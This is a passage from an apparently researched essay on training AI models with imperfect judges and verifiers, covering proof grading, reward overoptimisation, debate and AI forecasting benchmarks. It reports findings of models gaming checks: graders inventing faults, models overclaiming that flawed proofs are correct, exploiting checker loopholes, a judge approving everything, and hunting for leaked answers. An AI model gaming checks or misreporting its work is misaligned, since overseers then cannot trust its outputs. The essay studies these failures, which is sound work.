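3. All five write a summary.
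4. Each player reads the five summaries and votes on who the spy is.
5. Players earn a reward for a correct vote, and writers lose reward when they attract votes.

To avoid suspicion, a writer has to write a summary that looks complete. In a version for creative writing, ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the untrained one on 80% of prompts from one benchmark and 85% from another.

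However, only the voting half of the game is verifiable. The environment records who the spy was, so each vote can be marked right or wrong. A writer's reward depends on the votes themselves, which are a learned judge's judgements, and the pseudocode in *From RLVR to RLSVR* labels that reward "non-verifiable". The method's new element is training the judge against a known answer, so that it can improve along with the writer. In a mathematics version, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 68.2% to 79.5% when both parts were trained, but levelled off at about 72% when the judge was frozen.

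SpyRL did about as well as training on rubric scores from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, winning 48.9% of comparisons on one writing benchmark. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its scores. The game may therefore be a cheap replacement for a strong judge, though these results don't show that it can do much better than one. Training on the mathematics version of the game made the model worse at creative writing, where it won only 40.9% of comparisons with its untrained self.

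A strategy version could give four advisers a full briefing and a fifth the same briefing with a page missing. Training would reward advice that used the whole briefing. Among the four advisers with the same facts, though, it would reward better weighing of those facts only if the voters could already recognise it.

### Models that learn to grade proofs

In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language. They presented this as progress on hard-to-verify tasks, since a proof can run for pages and take an expert hours to mark. Sceptics replied that proofs can in principle be checked by translating them into a formal language and running a proof checker. Training might have built something like a proof checker into the model, which would not help with non-mathematical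 tasks such as planning a merger. Others thought OpenAI's description was fair, because proofs are much harder to mark than numerical answers, but were unsure whether the technique would work outside mathematics.

OpenAI did not explain its method at the time. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published one for the same kind of task, the DeepSeek system that Patel had mentioned to Sanderson. It has five parts:

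1. Mathematicians gave model-written proofs a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors).
2. A grader model learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. The closer its prediction, the higher its reward.
3. The grader could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing the faults. So the mathematicians also marked its reports, and a second model learned from those marks to check whether the faults were real.
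4. A proof-writing model trained on the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and that assessment counted for 24% of the reward.
5. When newer proofs became hard to mark, the grader read each one many times. If enough reports found a fault that the second model confirmed, the proof received the lowest score given. If no reading found a real fault, it received a 1.

The fourth part rewards the writer more for admitting a flaw than for bluffing. If the grader gives a proof 0, the writer receives 0.24 for admitting the flaw and describing it accurately, and nothing for claiming the proof is complete. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find the errors. The fifth part replaced all human marking in the last two rounds.

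The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these final proofs. The Putnam result is the best evidence for the view that checks can be built, because a learned judge that started from human marks, and had no answer key, took a model past the top human score.

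This was possible because mathematicians largely agree on what a valid proof is, and because a flaw in a proof is usually in a particular line, where a second reader can confirm it. The same check wouldn't work on a plan whose flaw is that customers will dislike the product, because a second reader couldn't find that flaw in any one line.

Repeated reading has a limit too. If one reading catches a flaw 10% of the time and the readings are independent, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is only about 0.1%. But if the grader never recognises that type of flaw, 64 readings are no better than one. Using different models as graders helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

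### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Let $p$ be the share of good answers among those a model writes. A judge approves good answers at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and bad ones at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). The expected reward is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p.$$

The first FPR on the right does not depend on what the model does, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The gap between the two rates, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, scales the training signal that remains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, when errors are random, the model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

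The formula helps to explain why checklists work. When Dash and colleagues had their larger judge grade whole answers, it passed 55% of the good ones and 29% of the bad ones, a gap of 0.26. When they had it check single requirements, it passed 86% of those that the answer met and 29% of those that the answer didn't, a gap of 0.57.

Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so tolerance also depends on the model.)

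The formula is much less reassuring when errors follow a pattern. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are excellent, 2% only look excellent, and the judge approves exactly these 3%. It approves every excellent answer and only 2% of the rest, so $J$ is about 0.98 and the judge appears nearly perfect. But both kinds of approved answer earn the same reward, and idealised training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If training continues until the judge approves everything, the result is:

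| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answers | 1% | 33% |
| Answers that only look excellent | 2% | 67% |
| Other answers | 97% | 0% |
| Answers the judge gets right | 98% | 33% |

Two in three approved answers are bad, both before and after training. The judge didn't change, but its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% because the model stopped writing the answers that were easy to reject. Training still made excellent answers 33 times as common, which may well be useful. Random errors at the same rate would have done far less harm, since no type of bad answer would have passed every time.

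Real training can do worse than this if the imitations are easier to learn than the real thing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when that happens. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones, and let $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the average directions of parameter change that favour accepted wrong answers, right answers and rejected answers. The wrong share grows whenever

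$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N)+q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The second term is never negative. It reflects that accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how common they already are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The first term is positive if learning to write right answers also helps the model write convincing wrong ones. It can also be negative, and the wrong share shrinks if it is negative enough.

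Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The record holds the prompts, answers and verdicts, and it would look the same if some of the accepted answers had been wrong. They propose auditing some accepted answers to check whether they are actually correct. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and raised the share of right answers. An expert can do the audit in mathematics, but auditing better-than-expert judgment would require somebody who could already recognise it.

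*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) suggests another remedy, a judge whose scores match its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. In the example above, such a judge would give both the excellent answers and their imitations a score of 1/3. That would stop the imitations from outranking answers the judge could assess with more confidence, but it wouldn't separate them from the excellent answers.

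### What happens in training

Researchers measured the problem before today's reasoning models existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the true gain followed

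$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Larger reward models with more training data allowed more optimisation before the decline. In ordinary use, nobody has the true score and so nobody can see the peak.

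*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is still described both as robust to a checker's mistakes and as amplifying them. Gupta and Joshi argue that each description is right about different mistakes, depending mostly on whether the model can find an error and repeat it. Their best evidence comes from the controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted errors in the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. An error triggered by a different word held accuracy at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third error, which worked only half the time. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of which outcome would occur.

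Learned judges make many repeatable mistakes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changing an answer's format lowered judges' reliability more than changing its meaning. Format is easy for a model to control, so training is likely to exploit this weakness.

Models can game mechanical checks too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The scoring program tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label. Some models trained with verifiers repeated the labels instead of giving a rule, while models without such training never did. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two identical models, one with this check and one with a stricter check that first renamed the objects, so that a memorised list would fail. Only the model trained with the looser check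 learned the shortcut. The stricter check solved the problem, but people had to notice the loophole before they could design it.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks from proof checkers at the top to a model's own opinion at the bottom. They cite work that found a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth falls sharply once a reward stops being mechanical. They give no figures for the fall, but results from Gupta and Joshi suggest its size. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model judging answers on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. That is a steep drop for a subject where every question has a known answer. Ding and colleagues also cite a study in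 which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

Ding and colleagues also explain why citations and stated reasons are weak substitutes for a mechanical check. A medical model can point to a real shadow on an X-ray and still give the wrong diagnosis. A judge that confirms the shadow is there has checked the evidence but not the diagnosis. Most rubrics for strategic advice would have the same weakness, since a grader can use them to check whether a plan cites its sources and considers the risks, but not whether it will work.

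### When judging is easier than producing

Like a human rater, a learned judge can take a model beyond the judge's ability only if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Dash and colleagues found no such advantage in their small model. When a frozen copy of the model judged its later answers, its IFEval score stayed at 73.8%. When the judge and the writer shared parameters and trained together, the score fell to 55.1%, because the model could raise its reward by approving everything. With labelled examples and a penalty for excessive approval, the score reached 77.0%.

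The advantage can also shrink during training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that repeated self-evaluation needs evidence independent of both the model and its judge.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people expect checking a solution to be easier than producing one because they think of a biased sample of problems. He points out that the question of P versus NP, for example, is about problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

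One reply is that the judge doesn't have to handle every possible program, because it can require a proof that the program stops and reject any program without one. Such a judge rejects many good programs but never approves a bad one, so its $J$ is positive and the model has nothing to exploit. Some evidence suggests that this is the right way to err. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on code in which both sets of rewards had a $J$ of 0.3, but the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals. But a bold plan rarely comes with a proof. A judge of strategy that approved only what it could confirm would reject most of the plans whose merit experts had missed, which a better-than-expert judge would have to approve.

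Wentworth gave a less technical example in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer protected his family against it with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for the farmer's knowledge, but he had no way to tell it from the many worthless remedies on offer. Christiano, by contrast, thinks that in research, recognising good work is usually much easier than producing it. The smallpox case is consistent with his view, since a trial on a few dozen people could have shown that cowpox worked, although the results would have taken time.

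*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes making judging easier by having two models argue for opposite answers while a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If a conclusion depends on a million steps and each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges leave a single step for the judge to check. In the theory of computation, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems with two ideal debaters (PSPACE) than with one adviser who hands over a written solution (NP).

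Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help, while model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could rely on a mechanical check. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave judges the same information as the debaters (2024), debate did not reliably beat a judge working alone. Wang and colleagues write that few projects have turned the outcomes of such exchanges into training rewards for open-ended tasks.

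Debate works best when the last disputed step is something the judge can look up or calculate. Even a good debate about whether a company should enter a new market might come down to whether its competitors will cut their prices next year, which the judge can't look up or calculate.

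## Forecasting, where the answer arrives late

A judge who waited a year would know whether the competitors had cut their prices. Most forecasts eventually resolve, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, although forecasting is often listed with strategy and ethics as an unverifiable field. The results are late and noisy, but if a model can learn from enough of them, at least one kind of judgment has a verifier, and the fifth step of the thesis is wrong about forecasting.

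### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when $p=q$. So forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. If an event has a true chance of 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, it would average 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so forecasters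 would score better by exaggerating.

Pretraining relies on a proper scoring rule too. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and it does best on average by giving the true probabilities. Sometimes the next token is a typo that no good model would predict, so individual updates can move the model away from the true probabilities, but these errors average out over trillions of tokens. Noise alone therefore doesn't prevent learning, but forecasting questions are much scarcer than tokens.

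Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 90% on a series of questions where 70% is correct. The bolder forecaster does better by 0.08 each time the event happens and worse by 0.32 each time it doesn't. That averages out to a disadvantage of only 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by $d$, the average gap reaches two standard errors after

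$$n=\frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

independent questions. That is 84 questions for 70% against 90%, and about 1,300 for 70% against 75%. (Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.) A good test suite can tell a working program from a broken one in a single run. Independent questions are also harder to find than they seem, because one swing in public opinion can decide a dozen elections on the same night.

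### Hiding the future from the model

Developers can train a forecasting agent on live questions and wait for them to resolve. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent searches the web, states a probability and receives the negative Brier score as its reward when the question resolves. After eight consecutive days of training, its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions had improved. This approach favours questions that resolve within days. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI", because a developer who changes a prompt today may wait months to learn whether it helped.

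The faster way is to take questions that have already resolved and have the model forecast as if from an earlier date. This works only if the model can't see what happened next. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the outcome can leak. It may be in the pretraining data, which developers can avoid by using only questions that resolved after that data ends. Or it may be in the material the model reads while forecasting, which is much harder to prevent.

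A search engine's date filter does not reliably keep later information out of a forecasting test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that date-filtered Google searches returned information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions. When a model read the leaked pages, its Brier score improved from 0.24 to about 0.11. Pages can change after their publication date, and even when they don't, the search engine's choice of which pages to return can reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to that search only because of the events at the US Capitol in 2021.

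*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a defence in four layers:

1. The search engine filters results by date.
2. A language model reads the results and discards any that contain later information.
3. Tools that fetch data refuse to go past the cutoff.
4. The system blocks the websites that people use to settle the questions.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from later news reports will rarely produce one about it. A question about a company therefore hints that the company survived. Questions such as "Will this happen before June?" have a similar flaw, because they can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A developer who collects resolved questions in March will get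 too many that resolved yes.

Leaks do more harm in training than in testing. Reinforcement learning rewards any search that turns up the answer, so a model that can find leaks will learn to look for them. But careful work can keep leaks rare. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that eight of 1,024 audited news summaries contained the market price the model was supposed to predict, or a figure close to it.

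### How dividing by the standard deviation breaks the score

A proper score can stop being proper inside the training algorithm. The cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which follows the subtraction of the mean. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and half of a group's answers say 70% while the other half say 90%. The advantage of saying 90% is then:

| | If the event happens (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | On average |
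|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly moves the model away from 90%, because the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so only their frequency matters. Training then favors 90%, which scores better than 70% in seven cases out of ten. It would favor 99% over 90% for the same reason, so the model drifts toward certainty.

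*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this with a toy model that had to learn the true rate of yes answers in each of 20 categories. GRPO drove the model's forecasts to 99%, the highest value it could state, wherever the true rate was above half, and to 1% wherever it was below. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 24 percentage points. Removing the division reduced it to 0.2 points. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments had the same problem, with a gap of 29 points with the division and 4 without. Its accuracy, measured as how often its forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%, hardly differed, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

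They used a logarithmic score in these experiments and found the same bias when they analyzed the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the result to questions with more than two possible answers. In mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong, the same division speeds up learning on the hardest problems, which may be why the bias was easy to overlook. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, the author regrets not noticing the problem, which weakened the experiments with outcome rewards.

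### Results of training on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated by a program. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, it gave a probability of exactly zero. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model now sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

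Their best system used another algorithm without the division and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, the results were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

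The trained system beat o1, a leading model at the time and probably far larger. It closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market, though some of that improvement may have come from combining forecasts.

In a simulation, the model's bets against the market would also have returned more than 10%. A forecaster can profit by betting against a market even when the market is more accurate. If the price implies 60%, the true chance is 70% and the model predicts 90%, the model's error is twice the market's, but buying a $1 contract at 60 cents still earns 10 cents on average. If the simulated trades, which included an added cent for costs, were realistic, the model had some information that the price didn't reflect.

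Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated training questions automatically from news reports and let the model search only an offline archive. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger proprietary ones on events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, a modest case of transfer from a field where predictions are scored against outcomes.

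In 2026, an independent developer built an imitation of the internet as it stood on a given date, using old Wikipedia revisions, archived news and web pages, and financial and search-trend data. The developer did this because the model in an earlier version of the project had read a prepared summary for each question, and its accuracy levelled off at a point that depended on how much the summary contained. DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, was then trained to search the archive and forecast from what it found, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. On 100 questions from a spring 2026 tournament, all of which opened after the training questions had resolved, it clearly beat much larger proprietary models in the same environment. Its score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

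A hundred questions are barely enough to distinguish 70% from 90%, and the developer scored many versions of the model on the same hundred, so some of the best version's lead is probably luck. But one version entered live contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, so at least some of the skill carried over to the real internet. It did not beat the leading AI forecasters.

Some projects use the market price as the reward instead of the outcome. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias. The price moves every day and is much less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but it includes the traders' mistakes. The second step of the thesis then applies to traders as it does to raters, because a model gets no reward for seeing what the market has missed. The developer of the DeepSeek experiment found that training on prices brought quick gains on heavily traded questions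 but little improvement on others. One possible reason is that popular questions attract a lot of commentary, so the model learns to find somebody else's forecast instead of making its own.

An outcome also gives little information about which search or inference helped. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses a learned judge to score the forecasters against rubrics, even though outcomes exist.

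### Bots against the best human forecasters

The two main comparisons with people reached similar results in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half of the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction platforms. A program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and conflict deaths. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

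In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

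Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question, where 0 means a tie:

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
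| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were ahead, but it doesn't prove a tie either. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a true lead of 6 points for either side would be consistent with the data. Even a 6-point lead would be a big change from the 20-point defeat a year earlier. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

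Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, has changed his mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in late August. (He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.)

### An old human baseline and a visible price

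The Metaculus result is the sounder of the two, because ForecastBench's human forecasts are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. That is too few to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 90%. AI systems answer different and newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters had raised this problem. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July finding as the evidence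 from ForecastBench.

Copying is a more serious worry. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Dominus worked out what copying would earn. On the benchmark's index, 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
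|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could see. The baseline models would have scored better by repeating that price. None of the 527 entries did significantly better than the price after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, and both did significantly better without the correction. The superforecasters could also see the price, and some of them mentioned it in their reasoning. Copying the price therefore can't easily explain why Cassi's system matched them, but it does explain most of a typical AI entry's score.

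The market also beat ordinary AI systems in other measurements. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, an agent running GPT-5.5 with a standard set of tools had a Brier score 0.071 worse than the market's. Trained people can sometimes beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket the day before the election. But all 16 races were on one night, and in several of them the superforecasters were more confident than the market in Democrats who won, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 16 independent ones.

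The questions also favour machines in some ways. *Not So Fast* objects that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. Most of the evidence also concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says the benchmark's questions range from a week to ten years ahead, but Cassi's entry dates from May 2026, so by mid-July its forecasts could have been tested only against outcomes up to about ten weeks away.

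### What produced the gains

A defender of the thesis can accept that AI has caught up with superforecasters and ask what training produced that result. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the most successful approach in tournaments as a general model, such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, combined with a system that gathers relevant information. The forecasting company Mantic says that, as far as it knows, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

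Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. Developers call the system built around the models a scaffold. The scaffold makes a large difference, since Metaculus's ten best bots roughly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

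Better general models probably matter more than scaffolds. Alexander puts general models only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, a good scaffold adds about as much as six months of general progress, which is too little to explain all the improvement since 2024. General progress comes partly from pretraining and partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so the rise in forecasting skill may be transfer from that training. Tournament results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning.

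Training on outcomes may contribute more than this account suggests. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, combines commercial models with some it trained itself, and other companies disclose little. The experiments with small models show that models can learn something from outcomes. Even in those experiments, Xu and colleagues warn, training may get credit for correcting a model's stated probabilities, which a much simpler adjustment could do afterwards. They cite a calibrator of this kind that outperformed forecasting-specific training.

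A fair test would run the same model in the same scaffold with and without outcome training, add a simple calibrator to both versions, and compare them on new questions. If outcome training improved the Brier score by 0.01 and true chances were near 70%, then by the formula above the gap would reach two standard errors after about 340 independent questions, about a season's worth of tournament questions. Until somebody publishes such a test, the record supports the thesis and its critics about equally well. AI reached the level of top human forecasters largely without a verifier for forecasting, and it has not clearly passed them.

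### How much of the error is irreducible

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. Chess left machines a lot of room to surpass the best humans, but in forecasting, they argue, much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly a matter of chance.

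If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. Better forecasting can reduce only the second term. If superforecasters typically miss the true chance by 10 percentage points, that term adds only 0.01 per question to their score, so a perfect forecaster would beat them by no more than that. Averaging many people's forecasts already removes some of this error. According to the thesis, AI is limited in such fields because they lack a verifier. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even an excellent verifier would not make AI much more accurate than the experts, because the experts are already close to the best possible score.

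But $q$ depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given what superforecasters usually read. Someone who digs further finds a clue that is equally likely to move the chance to 90% or to 50%. The average irreducible error falls from 0.21 to $(0.09+0.25)/2=0.17$, an improvement as large as changing the forecast from 90% to 70% in the earlier example. How far a forecaster can surpass the best human teams therefore depends mainly on how much useful information those teams leave unread or fail to connect. An AI system can read far more than a team can, which should help much more with obscure questions than with a presidential election that thousands of people have already studied.

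The results so far fit the prediction, since the best systems match trained people but have no clear lead over them. The results would look the same, however, if AI were passing through the human level and still improving. Bots reached that level only in 2026, and detecting a small lead would take hundreds of questions. Most AI entries also have not yet reached whatever limit there is, because they do worse than a market price that superforecasters sometimes beat.

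### Questions that scoring can't reach

A verifier for forecasts works only if many questions resolve soon enough to be used in training. Forecasts about 2050 will resolve too late to train the next models. Developers could avoid the wait by pretraining a model only on text from before 1990 and scoring its forecasts for the following decades, but there is only one history to test it on, and the events of those decades are far from independent.

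Unprecedented events pose a different problem. Each one resolves, but there are too few similar cases to check whether a forecaster's 5% means one time in 20. Alexander reports that earlier in 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen. But he also says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests that good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to a field changing so fast.

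Conditional forecasts matter most for decisions, but only some of them can be scored against outcomes. If a forecaster estimates the chance of a market crash under each possible winner of an election, only the forecast for the actual winner can be scored. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to still rated AI systems below top superforecasters.

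Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not show whether the condition caused the outcome, which is what people care about. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy. A bad economy might cause the victory and then continue into 2027, so a forecaster could correctly link the two even if the victory didn't hurt the economy. To score the causal claim, someone would have to observe the same year with the other party in power.

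Researchers at the institute are trying this in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see the full range of outcomes under each choice.

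## Strategy and ethics, where outcomes are unclear or absent

A company can't go back and try a different strategy from the same starting point, so it sees only one result, which comes late and depends partly on luck. But it does eventually make or lose money, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in ethics. If a hospital gives its last ventilator to the younger of two patients, the doctors will find out who survives, but they can't judge from that whether they chose rightly.

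The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that researchers can at least test forecasting methods on shorter-term or older predictions, but that in ethics no such evidence ever becomes available. People can learn how moral opinion changes and where it converges, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right. The lack of a check in strategy is therefore a practical problem that better tools might reduce, while in ethics it may depend on what moral claims are about.

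### One result and no control group

Ozzie Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* gives a typical strategic question: what mistakes is Microsoft making, if it aims to maximise its market value? Microsoft's market value is public, but nobody knows what it would have been under a different strategy.

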